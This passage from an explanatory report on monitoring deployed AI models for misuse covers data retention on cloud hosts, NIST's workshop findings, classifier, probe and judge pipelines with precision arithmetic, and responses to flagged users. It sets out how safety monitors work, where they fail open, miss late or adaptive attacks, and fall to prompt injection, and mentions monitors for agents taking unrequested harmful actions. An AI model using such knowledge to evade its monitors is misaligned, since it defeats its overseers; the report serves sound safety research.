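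It is unclear who has the Fable 5 data on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share it with Anthropic, but Anthropic states that it stays with the cloud provider. One of the two companies' pages may be out of date. For most of its own models, Google logs requests only after a filter detects something suspicious, and then keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which larger companies often have, are exempt from this logging by default. Microsoft doesn't let OpenAI see requests that customers send to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, although Microsoft staff may read a sample after a filter detects signs of abuse.

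Under a zero-retention contract, the developer keeps less content than on any other hosted route, though rarely none. Even then, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but the developer generally can't go back to earlier requests after noticing something odd. OpenAI can see the least content from customers with these contracts, and it gives them the most explicit responsibility for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

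None of the companies on these routes normally sees what happens after a user copies an answer into an email. Agents are a partial exception, because an agent reads what its tools send back. If an agent breaks into a server, the session record may include files from that server.

### NIST's study of monitoring

Practitioners have complained about scattered records for some time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects such complaints. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST-run consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme.

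The result is a catalogue of opinions and does not measure how much monitoring any company does. The organisers made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes and are anonymous. The organisers report a total attendance of over 250, but the three attendance figures add up to 216. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and about 24 as working for computing or hosting companies. Many of the remarks about companies' motives therefore probably came from people outside those companies.

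The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and produces good output.
- **Security:** whether it is secure against attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
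- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

This scheme classifies misuse as a security matter, but the report puts the tracking of terms-of-service violations under compliance and the downstream effects of open-weight models under large-scale impacts. If a company gave each category to a different team, each team could see only part of the misuse. On compliance, a participant said many organisations do not monitor for people who modify models to produce child sexual abuse material and other forbidden content.

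Rao and colleagues found two separate problems with records. The first is technical and operational. An AI product runs on many machines, and an agent may call on tools or other agents elsewhere, so even a single company can struggle to assemble one complete log. The second is that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Better logging software would help with the first problem, but for the second, companies also need permission and a reason to share what they have.

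Participants thought companies had weak reasons to monitor how their models are used. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, companies compete to release products quickly, and few rules require them to consider harm to other people. Participants also thought companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that some could gain by withholding useful but embarrassing information. This is plausible, since the company that monitors pays for staff and computing while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be defrauded. Still, a developer with a reputation to protect has some reason to monitor use even if no customer asks it to.

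### Developer, host or deployer

Workshop participants discussed who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues recorded it as an open question. There is a reasonable case for each of the three companies in the chain.

The developer knows the model best, because it has tested what the model can do and probably knows which tricks get past its safeguards. It may also see traffic from thousands of deployers, so it could notice one attacker using several products. Only the developer can retrain a hosted model, and it is usually the company that made the promise to a government. But it often can't see who the user is, and on some cloud platforms it can't see the requests either.

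The host is better placed to monitor traffic that the developer cannot see. It has its customers' billing details, can suspend access quickly, and might notice a customer who moves from one developer's model to another after a refusal. But customers pay a cloud company partly for confidentiality, and a host that sells dozens of models would have to apply dozens of usage policies. It may also know little about a particular model's weaknesses.

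The deployer knows the customer and what the product is for. The small firm that sells the estate agents' assistant would immediately see why a message about a "new account for your deposit" is worrying, whereas a developer might take it for an ordinary business letter. But the firm may have no one to read alerts, and it would lose a paying customer if it closed the account. It also sees only its own users, and some deployers misuse the model themselves.

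Sharing the duty to watch for misuse makes sense because different companies see different parts of how a model is used. Suppose three cloud companies each raise an alert after 50 suspicious requests from one person, and an attacker sends 30 through each. None of them raises an alert, although together they have seen 90. Sharing logs is difficult, according to the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, because the logs may contain personal data or material that a company has promised to keep confidential. Sharing only account identifiers and the type of suspected misuse would be easier to justify, though even this could harm someone whom a filter had wrongly flagged.

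Misuse can go unchecked when each company relies on another to stop it. AWS makes its customers responsible for what their end users enter and generate, and it sends enquiries about possible violations to the email address on the customer's account. In the estate agents' example, the small firm might assume the developer's safeguards and the host's filters would stop any fraud. The host flags some messages and emails the firm, whose owner takes the email for a false alarm. The developer never sees the messages and assumes the host is dealing with them. AWS can suspend a customer that doesn't reply, but a reply saying all is well might be enough to keep the account open.

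One way to close the gap is to make the developer responsible for every route through which it sells a hosted model, unless another named company has accepted the duty in writing. The company that holds the logs would review them, and the deployer would have to identify a flagged customer within a fixed time. Developers sometimes understate their power to arrange this. A developer can require a host to monitor use even when the developer does not receive the data. For example, AWS reviews Fable 5 traffic because Anthropic made human review a condition of access to the model. A small developer would find it harder to impose such terms on a large cloud company, which could decline to sell its model.

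### Privacy and retention

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal disputes, and companies send them patients' records and unpublished accounts. A log that helps catch a few fraudsters also contains all of this information, which employees could misuse, thieves could steal and courts could demand.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, which is the argument for keeping a log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Espionage and data extortion may also look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic therefore required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, including for business customers that had previously used its models with no data retention.

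Keeping requests for thirty days is a compromise, and it mainly loses evidence of misuse that is slow or discovered late. If the bank impersonated by the forty accounts for six weeks complained on day 42, the developer would already have deleted the requests from roughly the first 12 days. Many fraud victims would take longer than that to complain.

Companies can reduce this loss by keeping flagged material for longer, as Anthropic does. Most harmless users are still protected, because their conversations are deleted on schedule. But that deletion also removes any misuse the filter missed, so the developer can't search old traffic after it learns of a new method of attack, and an auditor can't estimate how much misuse went unnoticed. Users who are wrongly flagged also have their conversations kept longer. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged traffic would help auditors estimate what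 the filter missed. OpenAI already allows something similar for one of its services, where it may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content for automated review.

Automated summaries hide individuals altogether. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group without identifying the people in it. A developer could learn from such a tool that requests for fake product reviews had doubled in a month, but not which accounts to investigate, unless it had kept a way to trace the summaries back to the original conversations. A method that hides small groups could also hide a lone attacker. Clio's creators describe a trade-off between privacy and detail and, as Rao and colleagues note, warn that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended.

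Restricting who can read the logs preserves more evidence than keeping no logs. Anthropic states that, by default, its staff cannot read conversations kept under the 30-day rule. It says that only a small group of approved reviewers may open flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Customers mostly have to trust Anthropic on this, although eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get records of access.

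Many businesses were unwilling to accept even this. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that its requirement would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". On 19 August OpenAI announced a rival approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system checks related requests for patterns while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff cannot read the content even when the system flags it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

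Anthropic followed in September with a similar scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic that can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and send alerts directly to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to review the alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer therefore has to staff the alert queue.

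These schemes suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's login. They are less suitable when the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, or when one of its clients is responsible and the customer wants to keep that client's business. Microsoft also warns that its detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the material. OpenAI at least gets a signal it could act on, but if a customer disputes an alert, OpenAI can't check the conversation unless the customer shares it. OpenAI reserves the right to store and review flagged content from a particular customer when it needs to investigate severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would also warn a customer who is responsible for the misuse.

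There is also a temporary gap, because eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention until Anthropic's scheme is ready. AWS has set 31 December 2026 as the end date for this on Bedrock. Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that its filters and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but by its own earlier reasoning, those filters will miss attacks that are visible only over time. The eligible customers may be unlikely attackers, but Anthropic has reported thefts of business customers' credentials. Anthropic softened its rule within three months of introducing it, which fits what participants in the NIST workshops said about competition. This doesn't prove that competition was the reason, because Anthropic says it designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries that had real difficulty with the original rule.

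### Open-weight models after download

A developer can't control downloaded copies of its open-weight model. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Cloud companies may still be able to watch how open-weight models are used. Many people use these models on rented servers because they don't have suitable machines, and a cloud company that runs the model for them handles every request, though it often keeps no record by default. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Google Cloud turns off request logging by default for the open models it hosts. If governments want some monitoring of open-weight models, these hosts are probably the most practical place to start. Determined offenders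 would move to their own machines, though careless ones might not.

A developer of open-weight models can still make several useful promises about misuse, provided that it describes them accurately.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer can test what the model would help a criminal do, including after someone has retrained it to remove its refusals. Testing matters more here than for a hosted model because the developer can't reverse the decision to publish. The developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service for the first few months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

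A licence can forbid fraud and other misuse, as Meta's Llama 4 licence does. A fraudster will ignore it, and the developer may never find out. Licence terms are more useful against companies that the developer can identify and that have something to lose, so a developer could use them to require businesses that host its model to accept complaints and act on them.

**Tracking modified versions.** People often publish altered models on public websites, sometimes advertising that they have removed the safeguards. The developer can search for these models and ask the websites to take them down, but this takes continuing staff time and misses versions shared privately.

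The developer can collect cases of misuse from hosts, researchers, police and victims, and publish a report on them. The report would cover only the misuse that somebody noticed and connected with the model, so it could not show how common misuse is.

None of these matches the monitoring that a developer of a hosted model can do. A company that endorses the G7 code's action on "patterns of misuse" and then publishes a model's weights can honestly promise to investigate cases that others report, but not to find the patterns itself.

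Defenders of open release reply that the privacy that makes open models hard to monitor also benefits users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a developer's data retention policy or worry that a cloud company will change its terms. They also argue that open release lets outside researchers study a model's flaws and gives small security teams a tool they can use without applying for verified access.

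They also argue that critics compare open-weight models with an ideal of hosted monitoring that doesn't exist. The zero-retention contracts and exemptions described above partly support this argument. Even so, a developer that hosts its own model can usually filter each request and close an account.

The most important disagreement is about uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with not having it. Defenders of releasing weights point out that a fraudster also needs victims' addresses and a bank account, and that banks and email providers can still intervene. If other tools would write the scam letter equally well, withholding the weights prevents little fraud. This argument is persuasive for scam letters but much weaker for a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, because there may be few later chances to intervene and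 the developer can't withdraw the model if its tests were wrong.

Some developers release both hosted models and models that people can download, so a promise has to specify which ones it covers. OpenAI can close the account of someone who misuses its hosted models, but that person can still download gpt-oss, a less capable model, and continue.

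## Detecting misuse among millions of harmless requests

A company that holds records of how people use its model still has to find the few conversations that involve misuse. If a service handles a million conversations a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading one day's conversations would take more than 83,000 hours. Companies therefore use software to check every conversation and pass a small share to human reviewers. Because misuse is rare, most of the conversations those reviewers read are harmless too.

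### From a first check to a human reviewer

A full monitoring system has four stages. In the first, a classifier, which is a small program that sorts items into categories, scores each request for signs of misuse and often scores the answer too. Because it handles all the traffic, its designers accept some loss of accuracy to keep it fast and inexpensive. They can also set it to flag generously, since a mistaken flag leads only to a second check. Suppose a user asks a hosted model for a text message telling a bank's customers to confirm their passwords on a linked page. The classifier would probably flag the fraudulent message, along with some genuine security notices that bank employees are drafting.

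A stronger model then examines whatever the classifier flagged. It can compare the whole conversation with the usage policy and might detect that the user also asked for a page that imitates the bank's website. The system can then block the answer, or deliver it and flag the account.

A person can spread harmful work over many harmless-looking requests, so companies also have to examine accounts and patterns of use. Software can add up an account's flags, look for other accounts with the same payment card or nearly identical requests, and rank the results for review. In the earlier example of forty accounts impersonating a bank, it might connect accounts that had each sent only a few messages. The software also has to allow for how much each customer uses the service. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, a harmless customer who has 200 conversations will collect about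 ten flags, more than a fraudster who has only three conversations. Some patterns take weeks to appear, but the software can only search records that the company hasn't yet deleted.

Human reviewers read the cases that remain. They can ask a deployer what its product is for, or recognise a security firm's routine work, but they are slow and don't always agree. Some cases skip the earlier stages because a bank or a researcher complains directly. A good complaint can also give the account software something new to search for.

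### Text classifiers, language-model judges and probes

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which requests or answers resemble misuse. It is fast and can check an answer in small batches while the model is still producing it. But it only covers the categories in its training examples and may lack context. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

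Their replacement is a single classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Red-teamers tried to get both systems to allow forbidden answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two failures are too few for a precise comparison, and the two designs guarded different models. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

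A general-purpose language model can act as a judge that reads a conversation and decides whether it breaks a written policy. A company can change what the judge looks for by rewriting the policy, without collecting thousands of new examples, and can ask it for reasons that a human reviewer can check. The main drawback is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A judge also adds delay if the user has to wait for its decision, and a very long session may be too long for it to read at once.

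A probe is a small classifier that works from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

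Developers have to train a new probe for each model, because activations differ between models. Only a company that runs the model can read the activations, so a deployer that uses the model through an API can't build its own probe. A probe also produces only a score, so a reviewer needs the text to understand the reason for it. Probes can also make errors on unfamiliar material. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and they had to change the probes' design and train them on more varied examples.

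Small savings on the first check matter because it runs on every request. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first check was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of requests. If the second check uses one unit of compute per request, then for every 100 requests the first uses about 33 units and the second uses 10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. A later version with a probe as its first check used about an eighth as much compute.

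The delay for users depends on whether an answer has to wait for the monitor. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, either inline, where they can stop an answer midway, or asynchronously, where they only observe. An asynchronous monitor need not slow anyone down, but a harmful answer may reach the user before the monitor flags it. An inline monitor needs a rule for what happens if it breaks down or takes too long. Under a "fail-open" rule the answer continues unchecked, and under a "fail-closed" rule it stops. A company that promises to monitor every request should state which rule it uses, because a fail-open monitor could miss everything during a fault while the service appears to run normally.

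### A probe for cyber misuse

Alfano and colleagues tested a probe for detecting hacking in long agent sessions. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters and works on Reflection AI's model Beam. Unlike a simple linear probe, it keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on 52,387 conversations from real deployments, automated attacks and outside suppliers, and tested it on 6,282 others, of which 2,828 contained at least one harmful chunk.

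For comparison, the researchers had their three language-model judges score every chunk from 0 to 100. They used a separate validation set to choose thresholds at which each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations, then repeated this with a 1% limit. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the most successful judge at the 5% limit.

| Result on the test set | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
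|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% setting, the probe's lead over Kimi K3 was 20 percentage points on chunks but only 1.5 points on whole conversations. Kimi K3 found nearly as many of the harmful conversations but missed more of the harmful steps within them. This matters to a company that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment. A company that only wants a list of conversations to review would gain little accuracy from the probe at this setting, but would save a lot of computing. At the 1% setting, the probe was clearly better on both measures. The best judge at that setting, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught only 73.3% of harmful conversations.

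The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on over a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test set. The judges were general-purpose models without this training. When false positives had to stay below 10%, all three judges did better than the probe on the 1,000 isolated harmful requests, which are less like the long sessions the probe was trained on.

The probe often raised its first flag late. It first flagged 279 of the harmful conversations before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 within it and 795 after it, and it never flagged the remaining 168. In more than a quarter of harmful conversations, a user or agent had completed at least one harmful step before any flag.

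The probe slowed Beam only slightly. With four processors serving Beam and a fifth running the probe, output fell by 0.6% when 64 people used the system at once. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the start of an answer rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Why most flags are false

About 45% of the conversations in that test set were harmful. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2,660 harmful conversations and about 188 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 93%. That share would be much lower on live traffic, where the base rate, the share of all use that is misuse, is probably far below 45%.

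Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations on a hypothetical service are harmful. A monitor that catches 93% of them correctly flags 93 conversations. If it also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it raises about 50,000 false alarms. Its precision is therefore about 0.2%, and a reviewer would have to read more than 500 flagged conversations for each harmful one.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let N be the number of conversations, b the base rate, r the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. There are N × b harmful conversations, so the monitor raises N × b × r true flags. There are N × (1 − b) harmless ones, so it raises N × (1 − b) × f false flags. Precision is the number of true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

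precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more misuse hardly improves precision when b is small. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations, its precision would still be about 0.2%. Reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to only about 1.8%, but the monitor would flag 90% fewer innocent people.

A second stage helps much more. Suppose a stronger model examines the 50,088 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 84 true flags and 500 false ones remain, which raises precision to about 14%. At five minutes per conversation, human reviewers would need about 49 hours to read them, compared with over 4,100 hours for everything the first stage flagged. However, the second stage also discards about 9 of the 100 harmful conversations, in addition to the 7 that the first stage missed.

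Before any monitoring, there is one harmful conversation for every 9,999 harmless ones. The first stage multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations by r / f, which is 0.93 / 0.05, or 18.6, and gives one true flag for about every 538 false ones. The second stage multiplies the ratio by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, and gives one true flag for about every six false ones. The next table applies the same two stages to other base rates.

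| Harmful conversations | Precision after the first stage | Precision after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 94% |

The same system could therefore be right about most of the people it flags in one product and wrong about most of them in another. Precision also varies by type of misuse, since there are probably many more attempts at petty fraud than at building a biological weapon.

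The second stage may perform worse in practice than in this example, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones the first monitor flagged, such as a security tester's ordinary work, and these are harder to tell apart from misuse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless conversations might wrongly flag 10% of these. In the example, that would leave about 5,000 false flags instead of 500, and precision would fall to about 1.6%.

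### When a conversation becomes harmful

Most tests of monitors count a flag as correct wherever it falls in a harmful conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, asked instead whether monitors raise their first flag at the right time. They built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and used them to test 17 monitor configurations, mostly language models with different instructions. In some transcripts, a user pursues a harmful goal over a series of requests. In others, the user is innocent and an outsider has used prompt injection. The set also contains harmless transcripts and versions in which the agent refuses.

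The researchers gave each harmful transcript a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, and a monitor's first flag counts only if it falls within that range.

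When at most 10% of harmless transcripts could be flagged, most configurations caught between 78% and 96% of the transcripts in which a user pursued a harmful goal. But they raised their first flag inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all of the shortfall came from flags raised before the window, many of them on preparatory steps.

Early flags can be correct, though. Under a usage policy that forbids writing phishing emails, the misuse would start at message 14, when the agent drafted one, and a flag there would be correct. One monitor's in-window score was only 17% largely because it flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, and most companies would want that flag. Early flags are more worrying when the user has not yet done anything that a reviewer could identify as harmful. The researchers read a sample of 21 early flags and found one with no harmful content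 before it.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. A language model that judged the intent behind the requests and other messages could barely distinguish prompt injection from harmless work, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.985 when it judged the agent's current action instead. This makes sense because the user in the prompt injection transcripts asked for nothing wrong. On transcripts with a harmful user, the change only lowered the score from 0.960 to 0.952.

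Refusals caused many false alarms. The researchers made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such flags are a nuisance if they block the conversation, because the agent has already declined. But a refused request is evidence of what the user wanted, so a company may want to keep the flag for its account review. It could use one rule for interrupting a conversation and another for recording what happened.

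These results are only a rough guide to real agents. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools' results. Language models also marked where harm began in the transcripts with a harmful user. In a check of 40 of these transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5%. Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds on the same transcripts they used to score the monitors. When they chose thresholds on separate transcripts instead, the in-window scores of monitors running on Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The 10% limit on false positives is also high, since it would allow 100,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

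### From the laboratory to live traffic

A monitor's false positive rate can change a great deal with the traffic it screens. At the same 5% setting, the probe built by Alfano and colleagues flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from their synthetic campaign, 6.9% of those from real deployments, and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. In the illustration, a rate of 0.56% would mean about 5,600 false flags instead of 50,000. A company cannot tell which of these rates is closest to its own without running the monitor on its own traffic.

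A developer can test a misuse monitor safely by letting it score live traffic without blocking anything. The developer can then measure the share of conversations flagged and have people check a sample of the flags to estimate the monitor's precision. Estimating how much misuse the monitor missed requires checking a sample of unflagged traffic, which would have to be very large if misuse is rare.

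Labels can also be wrong in laboratory tests. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks that the probe had flagged but the AI judge had labeled harmless, and many seemed to be harmful. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be the judge's, which could make the probe look worse than it is. Leaving out the chunks that the judge found unclear could also have inflated the probe's measured performance.

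Real attackers also change their behaviour when a monitor stops them. In another test, the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When they counted every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response as blocked, successful attacks fell from 8.27% of all attempts to 0.56%. But these attacks were designed for a system without the probe, and an attacker who got repeated feedback from it might adapt and do better.

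### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a live pipeline with all four stages. Fast classifiers check every conversation for topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If one flags a conversation, a second model trained for safety decisions compares it with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs probes that pause an answer when the model's activations suggest harmful content. The answer resumes if a separate check finds nothing wrong, so only users whose conversations look suspicious have to wait.

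OpenAI may give accounts that reach defined risk thresholds a deeper automated review, and in certain cases a person reviews them. It gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Deployers can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI respond to one user instead of a whole product. The identifier is optional, so this depends on the deployer's cooperation.

OpenAI's pipeline checks every conversation, but only for two areas of risk. The fraudulent bank message would probably fall under neither, so OpenAI would need other monitors to catch it. The published account also gives little idea of the pipeline's precision on live traffic. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult material, including borderline cases from real use, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. It reports that its second-stage monitor performs about as well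 as the one for GPT-5.5, but readers can't calculate from that how many innocent users OpenAI flags.

Outside testers have found some evidence that such a layer is useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model with and without its biological classifiers. On one set of dangerous requests, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while every version with full safeguards refused every request. At least on this test, the classifiers made up for a weakness in the model's training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

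OpenAI runs a separate monitor alongside the agent to detect harmful acts that the user did not ask for. The monitor can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can happen before it intervenes. For some API requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, the system cannot join the requests into a complete record or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for models used inside the company, starting with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and then human responders.

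OpenAI's threat reports give examples of what its investigators found, but they are a poor measure of how well its monitoring works. If the number of disrupted networks rises from one year to the next, OpenAI may have improved its monitoring, or more people may be misusing its models.

In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a text classifier. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University's summary, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. When the researchers ran the system on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic after both stages. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

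Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would ultimately be flagged. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any correct flags, although UNU calls it a false positive rate. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at most a fifth of the 500 flags could be correct. Like OpenAI's pipeline, this system has a narrow target, because Anthropic trained and tested it on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

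Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The study that informed them, by Kramár and colleagues, covers only users' prompts, not the model's answers. The researchers tested a combined system that allows requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

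Anthropic's second stage can overrule any flag from the first, whereas in Google's design a high probe score is final. This saves computing, but the system acts on the probe's confident mistakes without a second check. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. They suggest using probes together with measures aimed at individual users.

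## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

Even after two rounds of automated checks, most of the flags that reach a human reviewer may be wrong. Closing every flagged account would then mostly punish harmless people, but waiting for certainty would let some serious misuse continue. Companies therefore need a range of responses, and the more a response could hurt an innocent user, the better the evidence for it should be.

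### From a refusal to a call to the police

The table lists six responses from mildest to most severe, with the evidence that each should reasonably require.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the flag is wrong | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | An automated flag on one request | The user loses one answer | Rephrase the request or ask elsewhere |
| Warn the user | A second check that identifies the broken rule | Annoyance, and some users may avoid legitimate subjects | Continue, knowing that the company is watching |
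| Limit features | Repeated flags, or one serious flag read in context | The user loses useful help, such as with security testing | Use the rest of the service or open another account |
| Suspend the account | A human reviewer's finding of serious or repeated misuse | The user loses saved work and perhaps income | Appeal, open another account or change to another model |
| Tell other companies | Confirmed serious misuse, and signs that the user will move | Several services may exclude an innocent person | Use a company outside the arrangement, or an open-weight model |
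| Tell the police | Trained reviewers' finding of a credible threat of serious harm | Police may question or search an innocent person | Keep using the model, unless the company also closes the account |

A company doesn't have to try these in order. Someone who describes a plan to attack a school tomorrow should not get a warning first.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination as responses to violations. The company considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Warnings probably work best on careless users. A fraudster with forty accounts who gets a warning on one could abandon the rest before investigators connect the accounts.

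Limits are useful when a company is worried about a user but knows little about them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. If the system misjudged a crime novelist, the novelist would get less detail or have to start a new chat, which is irritating but easy to fix.

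Suspension does more damage, particularly when the account belongs to a deployer. Suspending the small firm behind the estate agents' writing assistant would cut off every estate agent who used the product, when the developer could have asked the firm to remove one customer. OpenAI lets users appeal and reverses the action if they succeed. But it says only that it "may" tell them the reasons, and a user who doesn't know which conversation caused the suspension can't explain, for example, that it was a scene from a novel. Withholding some details may be justified, since a full explanation would show an offender how to avoid the monitor, but a company could still name the rule and the date.

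A suspended user can usually return under another name. Sharing a warning with other companies makes this harder, but it also spreads any mistakes the first company made. A company that receives the warning may never have seen the original conversation, so it can't judge an appeal properly. It would be safer for that company to treat the warning as a reason to review the person's account rather than close it.

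Before involving the police, a company can sometimes tell someone close to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult name one trusted person, whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. This would be a poor response to a threat against others, because the trusted person could be the intended victim.

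Suspending a user who makes violent threats also serves a different purpose from reporting them to the police. Suspension stops the model from helping them, but they may be just as dangerous afterwards, and the company can no longer see what they write. A company that chooses suspension as the milder response may leave potential victims no safer.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI chose only to suspend a flagged user who later committed one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about two dozen people.

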